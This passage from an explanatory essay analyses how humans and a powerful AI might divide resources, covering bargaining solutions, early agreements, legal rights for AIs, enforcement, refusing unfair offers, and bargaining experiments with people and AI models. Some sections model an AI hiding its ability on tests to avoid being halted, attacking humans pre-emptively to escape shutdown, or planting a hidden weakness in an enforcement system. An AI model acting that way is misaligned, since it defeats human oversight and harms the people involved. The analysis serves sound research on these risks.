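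Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in the first period to a share for the second, humans would halt only when no feasible division would be better than halting for one side and at least as good for the other. Without such a commitment, humans are more likely to halt the more independent the AI will be, the more bargaining power it will have, and the more humans would lose in a conflict.

An AI that cares moderately about humans might still have trouble persuading them to let it grow. In one set of calculations, Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Humans halted the AI's growth, to both sides' disadvantage, in 65% of cases when the AI had no concern for them and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8. The more caring AI had given them such good terms in the first period that they had more to lose by continuing. The figure fell to 43% at an alignment of 0.99,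 and these halts disappeared at 0.998. The percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose.

The model also assumes that humans can halt development together. If several companies or governments were building AI, each might continue because it expected the others to. Their shared ability to halt would then give them little leverage.

Humans also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and evaluators would detect the deception half the time. It will hide its ability whenever it loses less than 50 by doing so. Mohseni shows that if highly capable AIs are not too common, they will do this whether or not they are aligned. Humans can then learn little about an AI's ability from poor performance, and they can't infer whether an AI is aligned from catching it in the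 deception.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about the future can also make agreement easier. People buy fire insurance because they don't know whose house will burn down. In the same way, two parties who might each end up with almost everything or almost nothing may both prefer a guaranteed share.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) Suppose that without an agreement one country would control 10,000 units of resources and the other would have 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. If each has a 50% chance of winning, the gamble is worth the same to it as 100 guaranteed units, so each would prefer an equal split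 of 5,000 units. Both would prefer the equal split as long as neither country's chance of winning exceeded about 92%.

Self-interested bargaining can therefore produce equal shares even when the odds are far from equal. This result depends on both countries being strongly averse to risk, which an AI might not be.

Suppose humans and an AI are competing for control of 100 units. The winner will get 95 and the loser 5, and humans have a 20% chance of winning. If human utility is the square root of resources, the gamble is worth

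0.2 × √95 + 0.8 × √5 = 3.74

to them, the same as a guaranteed 14 units. An AI with linear utility expects 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 5 = 77 units, so it will concede up to 23. Both sides will accept any agreement that gives humans between 14 and 23 units, and the Nash solution gives them about 18. That is much better than the 5 they would get after losing, but still far below 50.

The table shows how the range changes with the odds and with the AI's attitude to risk.

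| Humans' chance of winning | Least humans will accept | Most an AI with linear utility will concede | Most an AI with square-root utility will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| 20% | 14.0 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| 40% | 27.5 | 41.0 | 54.5 |
| 50% | 35.9 | 50.0 | 64.1 |

Both sides would accept equal shares only if the odds are near even or the AI is also averse to risk, and even then they would accept other divisions too. With even odds and an AI that has linear utility, the Nash solution gives humans about 43 units, because they want to avoid the gamble more than the AI does.

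Forethought compares early agreements to choosing rules from behind a *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people don't know what position they will hold in society. The economist John Harsanyi and later Rawls used it to work out what impartial people would choose. But as Forethought acknowledges, the parties to an early agreement are only partly ignorant. Humans who know they have a 20% chance of winning would still be bargaining from weakness, so the agreement would reflect the power each side expects to have.

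Waiting makes the potential gain smaller on average. In the example, the guaranteed amounts that would satisfy both sides add up to 91 units, which leaves 9 to bargain over. Suppose humans will soon learn that their chance of winning is either zero or 40%, with both equally likely. There will be nothing to bargain over if it is zero and 13.5 units if it is 40%, for an average of 6.8, less than the 9 available now. Forethought finds that the side that is behind gains most from an early agreement, while the leader has a reason to hold out unless the other side offers it better terms.

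Rushing to agree is also risky, because people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. Forethought notes that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in the nation's wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests letting a later AI model cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. But if a dominant AI could influence that model, it could use such a clause to get out of its own agreement.

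Early agreements also depend on the winner keeping its word. If humans had agreed to take 18 units and the AI then won, it could gain 13 by leaving them 5. Humans who expected this would value the agreement no more than a guaranteed 7 units, and would rather compete. The AI would have similar doubts, because humans who won could take 95 units instead of 18. If the AI expected to keep the agreement but expected humans to break it, the agreement would be worth 66.6 units to it, less than the 77 it expects from competing. Both sides would therefore need a way to bind themselves.

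### Contract and property rights for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein think trade could provide a reason to keep the peace that a promise can't. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Their argument doesn't assume AIs are conscious. In a summary published by the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

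Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the authorities would support the company if the system resisted. An AI that expected this would have a reason to disable humans first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other. The first number in each cell is the human payoff.

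| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for both. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein accept that other orders are plausible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

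Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because it would benefit the AI at the humans' expense, and the AI would have little reason to believe that humans would keep respecting that right.

A contract promising peace would fail as well. If one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim could not sue. Courts can enforce much smaller contracts, such as one in which humans provide computing power and an AI provides a cure for a cancer. Each exchange benefits both sides, and an attack would end future exchanges.

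Trade could change the game. Suppose it is worth 300 a year to each side and each has a discount factor of 0.9. A permanent stream of trade is then worth 300 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3,000, which raises the peace payoff to 6,000. If humans don't attack, the AI now gets more from trading (6,000) than from attacking (5,000). The same is true for humans if the AI doesn't attack.

Peace is still not guaranteed. If either side expects an attack, it does better by attacking too, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace was irrational without trade, but trade makes it rational if each side trusts the other. A long record of honoured contracts could help build that trust.

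In this example, the arrangement also depends on trade being worth more than 200 a year to the AI, because otherwise the AI doesn't prefer peace. If it learned to make most of what it had been buying and the value of trade fell to 150, it would go back to attacking.

Salib and Goldstein accordingly limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humans but would take a risk in trying. They say far stronger systems may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Like Thompson, they expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for a long time, and the same objections apply. Mohseni accepts that contract and property rights can support repeated trade, but only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules.

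While the law is enforced, the rights could greatly change the division. If humans legally owned 60 of the 100 units and courts could protect that ownership, humans would have 60 to fall back on in any negotiation, whatever the AI could otherwise seize. But the AI could save its earnings and buy more computing power, which would make it stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that, wherever the rights affect behaviour at all, their expected effect is beneficial. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Both replies assume that courts could still collect the fines after the AI had grown stronger.

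### Who could enforce the terms?

In a *self-enforcing agreement*, each party complies because breaking the agreement would leave it worse off, even if no third party punished it. Forethought suggests that two powers could make such an agreement by growing in step and retaliating against small violations. Each would have to be able to see what the other was doing and care enough about the future, and no single violation could be decisive. The American and Soviet treaty limiting missile defences worked partly by keeping both countries vulnerable. An AI could similarly keep its data centres where humans could disable them, but it would have to go on accepting this vulnerability after it became able to end it.

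Forethought also considers agreements that expire after a fixed time, so that neither side has to commit to terms for a distant future it doesn't understand. But if one side has grown stronger by the time they renegotiate, it can demand better terms. Short agreements would therefore only postpone the problem for humans facing an increasingly powerful AI.

*Law* can bind powerful parties because many people enforce it together. Salib and Goldstein argue that judges, police and soldiers follow the law by default, and that changing what they all expect of one another is slow and difficult. A dominant AI might be able to ignore these people or replace them with machines it controlled. The penalty must also grow with what the AI could gain. A penalty of 20 units would deter an AI that could gain 13 by breaking an agreement, but not if growth had raised the possible gain to 1,300. Legal enforcement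 therefore requires that humans, or machines loyal to them, can still impose large losses on the AI.

*Other AIs* might be strong enough to impose those losses, but they would have to be willing to do so for the humans, and the dominant AI would have to be unable to defeat or bribe them. Purely self-interested AIs might prefer to join it in dividing the human share. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial military force run by AI systems that were bound to enforce their agreement. In principle, the two countries could check each other's work on it. Humans would find it harder to build such a force jointly with an AI that understood the design better than they did, because the AI could hide a weakness to exploit later. Mohseni concludes that if another AI enforces the terms, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them.

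A *constraint inside the AI* would avoid the need for a stronger enforcer. For example, the AI might be unable to choose any plan that left humans with less than their agreed share. Forethought discusses a related device for countries, in which a country installs AI systems that would damage it if it broke an agreement. The other country would still have to verify that the systems worked as described, which might be as hard as detecting a violation directly. Humans would have the same difficulty verifying an AI's constraints, and would also need to know that the AI would build them into any successor.

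Mohseni counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, since part of the AI's own design would protect human interests. It might be easier to achieve than other forms, because an AI could reliably keep one promise without caring about people in general. But an AI could evade a narrow promise. If it were bound to leave humans 20 units of land, it could give them 20 units of desert, unless the agreement also specified water and soil. The more contingencies humans wanted to cover, the closer they would come to asking the AI to understand and respect their interests.

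Humans can't avoid bargaining by asking for a commitment device, because the AI would have to agree to the device and its terms. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt development. They could then refuse to let it continue until they had a constraint they could verify. Once the AI was independent and they could no longer stop it, they would have nothing to offer in return.

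## Can humans gain by refusing unfair offers or ignoring threats?

If no court or rival AI can enforce fair terms, humans could try to enforce them by refusing unfair offers. An agreement needs both sides' consent, so when humans refuse, the AI loses whatever it would have gained. Humans also lose their own share, so they need a way to discourage unfair offers without losing every deal where the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair.

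### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a rule for responding to unfair offers. In its example, two agents can read each other's source code and will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. If one agent offers terms worth 14 to itself and 9 to the other, the other would get 1 more by accepting than it would without cooperation. But if others can see that an agent accepts such terms, they have no reason to offer it anything better.

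Demanding 12 and refusing everything else solves that problem, but it leaves both agents with 8 if one sincerely believes a fair split gives it 13 and the other 11. Yudkowsky would accept, for example, terms worth 11 to that agent and 10 to the other. Both still get more than 8, but the agent with the larger claim gets less than the 12 it would have had under equal terms, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair. The general principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

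People later extended the rule to final offers. The party that receives an unfair offer accepts it with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better, on average, by offering the fair split.

Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units to divide, neither gets anything without an agreement, and humans consider 50 each fair. The AI offers 20 and would keep 80. If humans accept with probability *p*, the AI expects 80*p*, which is less than 50 if *p* is below 5/8. The table shows this limit on *p* for several offers. In this example, humans accept each unfair offer with a probability slightly below its limit, so the AI expects just under 50 from any unfair offer.

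| Offer to humans | AI keeps | Limit on acceptance probability | Average human payoff at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 0.91 | 40.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.625 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.53 | 2.6 |

An AI that honestly thinks it deserves 55 units therefore loses the deal only about one time in eleven. If the parties can still negotiate, humans could skip the lottery and accept 20 units on condition that the AI leaves just over 30 of its 80 unused. The AI would again end up with slightly less than 50, but humans would get 20 for certain.

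The penalty for an unfair offer can be small, but it can't be zero. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader named Stuart suggested giving each party what the other considers fair for it. If humans thought the AI should have 50 and the AI thought humans should have 45, the AI would get 50, humans would get 45, and the remaining 5 would be wasted. Another reader objected that the AI would get 50 however little it left for humans, so it would face no penalty for leaving them nothing. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

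Humans also need to know how much the AI values what it keeps. Suppose the AI claims that every unit beyond its first 60 is worth only half as much to it. Its 80 units would then seem to be worth 70, and humans would accept with a probability of almost 50 ÷ 70, or 0.71. If the claim was false, the AI would average about 57 units, more than the 50 it would get by making a fair offer.

### Refusing an AI that can seize 90 units

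If the AI can seize 90 units and leave humans with nothing, no refusal can push it below 90. Humans may consider 50 each fair, but they can't make the AI regret rejecting that split. Yudkowsky warns that a penalty must account for the other side's alternatives. Suppose a customer offers an unfairly low price for paperclips. Selling him only half as many as he wants doesn't punish him if he can buy the rest next door at the same price.

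Humans can still defend part of the 10 units that seizure would destroy. If they consider an equal split of this surplus fair, a fair agreement gives them 5 units and the AI 95. Suppose the AI offers 2 and would keep 98. It would gain 8 from the deal instead of 5, so humans should again accept with a probability just under 5/8. The AI then averages slightly less than

90 + 8 × 5/8 = 95,

and it would have done better by offering 5.

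Humans could try insisting on more, since an AI that was sure they would never accept less than 9 units would rather give them 9 than seize 90. But the AI could also insist on 9 of the 10 surplus units, and then there would be no deal. If both parties reason alike, each can expect the other to copy a greedier demand, which is a good argument for demanding only an equal split. The argument is less persuasive when one party is an AI that may reason very differently.

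Even a successful demand couldn't get humans more than 10 units. Refusing can protect only a share of what conflict would waste, and once the AI can seize resources without losing any, it loses nothing when humans refuse.

### Ignoring threats

Refusal is more useful against threats that would hurt the AI to carry out. In the earlier example of strategic threats, the AI could raise its share from 60 units to 72.5 by committing to an attack that would leave it with only 45.

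If humans never gave in to such threats, the AI would end up with 45 by making one and 60 by not making one. If it thought they would give in with probability *c*, the threat would pay on average only when

72.5 × c + 45 × (1 − c) > 60,

which means that *c* must be greater than about 0.55. Humans therefore don't need a perfect record of ignoring threats, as long as the AI expects them to stand firm about half the time.

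Ignoring a warning that the AI will seize 90 units achieves nothing, because the AI gains from seizing them whether or not humans give in.

### How the rule for dividing affects arming

The examples so far take each side's strength as given. If the parties can still invest in weapons, the rule they expect to use for dividing resources affects how much they invest. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models this with two parties who both claim a piece of land. Each also has its own land and a supply of labour, which it can use to make either guns or "butter", meaning everything people consume. More guns give a party a better chance of winning the disputed land in a fight, but leave less labour for making butter.

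After arming, the parties can divide the land peacefully. Both prefer a certain share to a gamble on all of it, because each extra piece of land adds less to output than the one before. They follow one of three rules. *Split-the-surplus*, also called the egalitarian solution, gives both parties the same gain over their payoffs from fighting. *Equal sacrifice* takes the most each party could get without pushing the other below its payoff from fighting, and makes both give up the same amount from that maximum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies between the two.

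Anbarci and colleagues proved that two identical parties arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and least under equal sacrifice. The less they arm under a rule, the higher their payoffs, because they each get half the disputed land under all three rules and additional guns only reduce what they produce. Nash's solution was too hard to compare analytically, but in simulations it resembled Kalai-Smorodinsky more than the other two rules.

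An example shows why the rules differ. Suppose humans and an AI, both with square-root utility, could fight over 100 units, with the winner taking everything. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning, its expected utility from fighting is 0.6 × √100 = 6, and the humans' is 4. Splitting the surplus equally keeps this gap of 2, so humans get 36 units, with a utility of 6, and the AI gets 64, with a utility of 8.

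Under equal sacrifice, the gap is the difference between the utilities the two sides would get from their best possible agreements. The AI could get at most 84 units, because humans would rather fight than accept fewer than 16. Humans could get at most 64. Those amounts give utilities of 9.17 and 8, a gap of only 1.17, so humans end up with 41.8 units.

| AI's chance of winning | Human share, split-the-surplus | Human share, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Human share, equal sacrifice |
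|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 36 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

Suppose the weapons that raise the AI's odds from 50% to 60% cost it the equivalent of 10 units. The AI would buy them under split-the-surplus, where they would bring it 14 more units, and under Kalai-Smorodinsky, where they would bring 10.7. It wouldn't buy them under equal sacrifice, where they would bring only 8.2. Humans face the same incentives, and if both sides buy weapons, the odds return to 50% and neither side gains anything from what it spent.

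Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can make everyone better off, even when nobody can enforce a limit on weapons. They suggest that diplomats who call threats unacceptable may help maintain such a norm, even as their own countries keep arming.

This gives a dominant AI much less reason to adopt the norm. In some numerical examples with very unequal parties, no rule was better for both. In the table, an AI with a 95% chance of winning would lose more than 6 units by switching from split-the-surplus to equal sacrifice. It would agree only if it saved more than that on weapons, and it would save nothing if it already had the weapons or needed them against rival AIs. The norm makes most sense while the two sides are about equally strong, but the AI would then have to keep following it after pulling ahead.

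### A solution that gives less weight to threats

Diffractor's search for a solution that depends less on threats led to the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the simplest case, one party chooses what to do and the other can only pay it to choose differently. Suppose the AI has three plans:

| Plan | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's favourite | 10 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 50 | 50 |
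| Spite | 0 | 55 |

Under the coco value, the AI would threaten the spiteful plan and end up with 77.5 units. Under the ROSE value, humans give it just enough to make cooperation as good for it as its favourite plan, so the AI gets 60 units and humans get 40. The spiteful plan has no effect on this split, because the AI wouldn't choose it for its own sake.

When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages the case where humans commit first and the case where the AI does. Whoever commits first takes as much of the surplus as possible, assuming the other party will do what is best for itself, and the other party gets the rest.

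The ROSE value differs clearly from Nash's solution when the AI can make disagreement worse for humans without making it better for itself. Suppose neither party gets anything without an agreement, and the AI then finds a way to reduce the human payoff from 0 to −50 if talks fail. Under Nash's solution, the human share falls from 50 units to 25, but under the ROSE value it stays at 50.

Ignoring a threat doesn't protect humans if the AI would gain from carrying it out. If the AI's preferred plan is to seize 90 units, and humans can only offer it resources not to, they get 10. They get only 5 if the AI can also make a demand that they must accept or reject. These match the 10 units humans got when seizure was an outside option and the 5 they got when it was the disagreement point.

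Under the ROSE value, an AI can also still gain from some threats. It can threaten to make every option except the one it wants worse for humans, although its gain depends on how much it wants that option, not on how badly it could hurt them. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, so the parties could agree on the method and still argue over the result. An AI that did better by making threats would need some other reason to use the method.

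### Different ideas of fairness and races to commit

Two parties who refuse unfair terms can end up fighting if they disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AIs that alter their own code so that they will always punish bullying. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

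The two solutions can be very close. If an AI could seize 90 units and humans had square-root utility, the Nash solution would give humans 3.33 units and the other would give them 3.82. If the AI insisted on the Nash solution and humans refused anything below 3.82, they would fight over half a unit. If humans instead randomized whether to accept the lower offer, they would accept it about 93% of the time. A 7% chance of war is far too high for such a small difference, so it would be better to accept 3.33 units on condition that the AI also gives up half a unit.

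Kokotajlo argues that agents may commit before they have thought of a compromise like this. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to any firm commitment it learns about in time, so whoever commits first can set the terms. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

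An AI might be able to commit itself to keeping 98 of 100 units just by changing its code, long before a human government could agree on a response. But humans could adopt and publish a policy of refusing unfair offers before anyone built such an AI. An AI that took the policy into account would have no reason to demand 98 units. However, an AI could settle on that demand without considering the policy, in the hope that humans would abandon their policy.

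*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster. Kokotajlo isn't certain commitment races will be a big problem, and worries mainly that AIs could make irreversible mistakes before they understand the danger.

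### Would the AI believe that humans will refuse?

Once an AI has made a final offer of 2 units, humans do better by taking it than by fighting and getting nothing. Humans' warning that they will refuse is therefore also a threat, and it works only if the AI expects them to carry it out.

In the example where neither side has a fallback, suppose the AI offers 20 units and isn't sure whether humans will follow their rule or accept whatever they can get. The less confident the AI is that humans will follow the rule, the more often the rule must have them refuse.

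| AI's confidence that humans will follow their rule | Highest acceptance probability that still deters an offer of 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.375 |
| Below 37.5% | None |

If the AI suspects that humans are bluffing, they need a harsher rule for refusing offers, which makes them more likely to lose a deal over an honest disagreement. If the AI is at least 62.5% sure that they are bluffing, even a rule of always refusing won't deter it.

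The same figures apply if the AI makes separate offers to many groups of humans and some accept any offer. If 20% of groups accept any offer, the rest must refuse 47% of the time to make an offer of 20 unprofitable. Each group would prefer that others do the refusing, so holding out together could be difficult.

Yudkowsky's agents can prove what they will do by showing each other their code, but humans can't. An AI that understood people well might still predict what they would do, but this would help humans only if they would actually refuse. Anger makes some refusals believable, and people in experiments turn down low offers at their own expense. A government choosing between 2 units and the destruction of its country may be less willing to refuse.

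Repeated dealings could make refusal more credible, because turning down a bad offer this year may bring better ones later. But humans would need to know what the AI was taking. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies bargaining in which one party claims resources and the other, who sees the claim imperfectly, decides whether to contest it. Some conflict occurs even when both know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when the second party's information is less accurate. When the interaction is repeated, the second party can deter aggressive claims if both sides see the same evidence of what was claimed, but deterrence may be impossible if only the second party sees it.

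An AI that acquired land and energy through thousands of separate purchases might be making this kind of claim. Public records trusted by both sides would let the AI see which purchases humans objected to and make it less likely to mistake a justified refusal for an attack. The records wouldn't help in a single, final settlement, where humans would have no later offers to influence by refusing.

Humans could instead hand the decision to a machine that follows a fixed rule and that neither side can switch off. But the machine might start a war over an offer that humans would rather have taken.

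## Do people and current AI systems share fairly when nothing compels them?

An AI that could seize 90 of 100 units might still leave humans a fair share if it cared about fairness. Nobody can test a dominant AI, but economists have studied for decades how people divide money when one of them has more power, and researchers have recently run bargaining tests on AI systems.

### What people give when they could keep everything

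In an *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers offer around 40% on average, and responders often reject very low offers.

Proposers may be generous only because they fear rejection. Experimenters check this with a *dictator game*, in which the "dictator" decides the split and the recipient cannot reject it. In basic versions, dictators give about 20% on average. Around a fifth of them choose an equal split, and a third give nothing. In a 2011 meta-analysis of many such experiments, Christoph Engel found that 64% of dictators gave something.

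A dictator is in the same position as an AI that could seize all 100 units at no cost. Bargaining theory gives the recipient nothing, because there is no surplus to bargain over, while fair-division theory gives the recipient half if both people have an equal claim to the money. The average gift is between the two, somewhat closer to nothing. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer about twice what dictators give, so fear of refusal seems to explain roughly half of a typical offer.

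Concern for the recipient probably explains only part of the rest. Many dictators apparently share partly to look decent, since giving fell by about half under double-blind procedures, where even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. An AI might also care about its reputation with developers or other AIs, but a bad reputation would harm it less once it became dominant.

John List in 2007 and Nicholas Bardsley in 2008 found that dictators also give less when they can take money from the recipient as well as give it. A dictator with a fixed taste for sharing who gives $2 in the ordinary game would still give $2, because that option remains available. The drop therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the axioms behind Nash's solution. One explanation is that giving nothing looks selfish when it is the worst thing a dictator can do, but looks restrained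 when the dictator could have taken the recipient's money.

Engel pooled the experiments and found no statistically significant difference when taking was allowed, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the evidence in 2014 and found a difference that was significant and large enough to matter. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the one important exception to Engel's otherwise robust meta-analysis.

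A dominant AI would always have the option of taking. If it judged itself as these dictators seem to judge themselves, it might consider 10 units a generous share for humans because it could have left them none.

How experimenters assign roles may also affect how much people share. In some experiments, everyone decides as a dictator before learning whose decision will count, which may prompt them to imagine being the recipient. Engel's meta-analysis didn't control for this. An AI that had already become dominant would know its role before deciding.

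### Do people make full use of a stronger fallback?

Some bargainers fall between equals and dictators because they would get something without an agreement, but not everything. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) gave pairs of people a sum of money to divide, and unequal payoffs if they failed to agree. The disagreement payoffs and the opponents changed from round to round, and both people knew all the amounts. Some pairs played Nash's game of simultaneous demands, and others bargained without a fixed procedure.

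Under the Nash solution with linear utility, a person whose fallback rises by one unit gets half a unit more from the agreement. In the experiment, the increase was only about a quarter of a unit. People similarly under-reacted to changes in their opponent's fallback. The pattern appeared in both games, in early and late rounds, and when the stakes changed moderately.

The table applies this result to humans and an AI dividing 100 units, assuming that humans would get nothing without an agreement.

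| AI's fallback | Human share under the Nash solution | Human share with half the predicted response | Would the AI gain by agreeing to the larger human share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| 60 | 20 | 35 | Yes |
| 80 | 10 | 30 | No |
| 90 | 5 | 27.5 | No |

People in the experiment agreed on divisions between an equal split and the one that threat-point bargaining predicts. But the same degree of restraint can't continue as one side grows stronger. If the AI's share moved only half as far from an equal split as threat-point bargaining predicts, the AI would get less than it could by refusing once its fallback exceeded about 67 units.

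Anbarci reports a later experiment that included such cases. Participants earned their fallbacks instead of having them assigned. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half the cake, so an equal split would have cost that person money. Participants in the less structured game responded more strongly to their bargaining positions, though still less than theory predicts. If an AI that could seize 90 units showed similar restraint, humans might get more than 5. They still couldn't get more than 10 unless the AI accepted less than it could seize.

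Anbarci and Feltovich found that a simple model in which people cared about each other's payoffs could explain the weak response to fallbacks in their first experiment, but risk aversion couldn't. Another possible explanation is that an equal split is a *focal point*, an obvious agreement for two people who both want to avoid failure. Concern for others could lead a dominant AI to make a real sacrifice, whereas a focal point only helps the parties choose among agreements that both prefer to failure. If the AI can seize 90 units, an equal split isn't one of those agreements.

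Economists also disagree about how far fairness is needed to explain this behaviour. Binmore has argued that the results of bargaining experiments broadly fit game theory, while Werner Güth and others think they make more sense if people care about what others get. The dispute is hard to settle because each experiment tests several assumptions together, including that participants understand the game and have stable preferences. A person who does not use a strong bargaining position may be kind, confused or worried about losing the deal.

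The outside-option experiment by Binmore and colleagues shows how easily someone could mistake self-interest for fairness. Outside-option theory predicted the agreements better than the usual method of treating the option as the disagreement point. The theory implies equal shares when the option is weak and terms that depend on the option's value when it is strong. A seller who could leave with 40 units but accepts an equal share of 50 might therefore look generous, although a purely selfish seller would do the same.

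The participants in all these experiments were also much more alike than humans and a dominant AI would be. They were people playing for modest sums, and the experimenter set the fallbacks and enforced the agreements. Participants could not use their winnings from one round to strengthen their bargaining position in the next.

### How people bargain with partners labelled as AI

A strong fallback can become a disadvantage in a larger group. The University of Nottingham describes research on groups whose members would get different amounts if they reached no agreement. If everyone has to agree, the theory predicts that a member with a better fallback will always get more. If a majority is enough, the others may leave that member out because it would want a larger share before agreeing. This could restrain a powerful AI in a committee, but only if the AI accepted majority decisions against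 it.

Three-party bargaining also lets people choose whom they deal with. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) used it to study whether people treat partners differently when those partners are labelled as AI. The sample was 2,234 people from 776 groups, recruited online in the United States. In each round, a group of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two members could agree on a division that left the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The group stayed together for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each person's bonus.

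The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but a person made every decision. Players couldn't see their own labels, so differences in earnings between those labelled "Human" and those labelled "AI" reflect how others responded to the label.

In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned an average of £0.73 per round and those presented as human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. The bias was already visible in opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4, and kept 6.3. An equal division would have given each player 4.

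Players labelled AI took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled human. Exclusion accounted for 29% of the gap in earnings, and worse terms within agreements for the other 71%. Even when all three players agreed, those labelled AI got about £0.12 less. The gap was larger when most of the group had the human label, and the researchers found little evidence that it changed over the ten rounds.

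Godazgar and colleagues expected people to treat an AI better if it represented a human, who would then benefit from its points. The gap was £0.16 in groups told that the AI players acted independently and £0.15 in groups told that they acted on someone's behalf, although the data can't rule out a modest effect.

These results also fall between a split based on power and an equal one, since most agreements included all three players even though any two could have shut out the third. But people were less generous to partners labelled AI. The experiment can't show whether they thought an AI would accept less or deserved less. Someone who expects a machine to accept any positive offer has a selfish reason to offer it little, as a proposer does in an ultimatum game.

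The experiment also did not directly test how an AI would treat humans, but it does suggest that people's sense of fairness depends partly on whom they think they are dealing with. An AI that learned to share by copying people might therefore share less generously with those it regarded as different. The bias could also weaken trust between humans and AIs much earlier. Salib and Goldstein hope that a record of honoured contracts will build it, but an AI whose partners regularly gave it worse terms would have less reason to trust humans.

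### How AI systems respond to a walk-away threat

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 240 teamwork tasks, 30 of which involved conflict with a teammate. In those 30 tasks, the model and its partner divided goods that each valued differently. The model was instructed to get the highest combined total for both sides, while the partner followed a script to push for its own terms and threaten to walk away.

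In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood with another group on a camping trip. Astra's group valued firewood most and the other group valued it least, and the highest possible combined score was 42 points. The other group offered a split with a combined score of 40. Astra pointed out that moving one package of firewood to its own group would raise the total to 42, but accepted the original offer when the other group threatened to leave both sides with 5 points each. It gave in to the threat in all three test runs, and in all three runs with more reasoning effort.

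Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra made arithmetic errors on the same task but did not concede. It repeated a split worth 42 points, and the partner accepted. Packages were worth 3, 4 or 5 points. The totals imply that both groups valued food at 4, that Astra's group valued firewood at 5 and water at 3, and that the other group valued firewood at 3 and water at 5. These values give the following payoffs.

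| Outcome | Model's group | Other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The split Astra accepted | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| The same split with one firewood package moved | 23 | 19 | 42 |
| The split Nemotron obtained | 27 | 15 | 42 |

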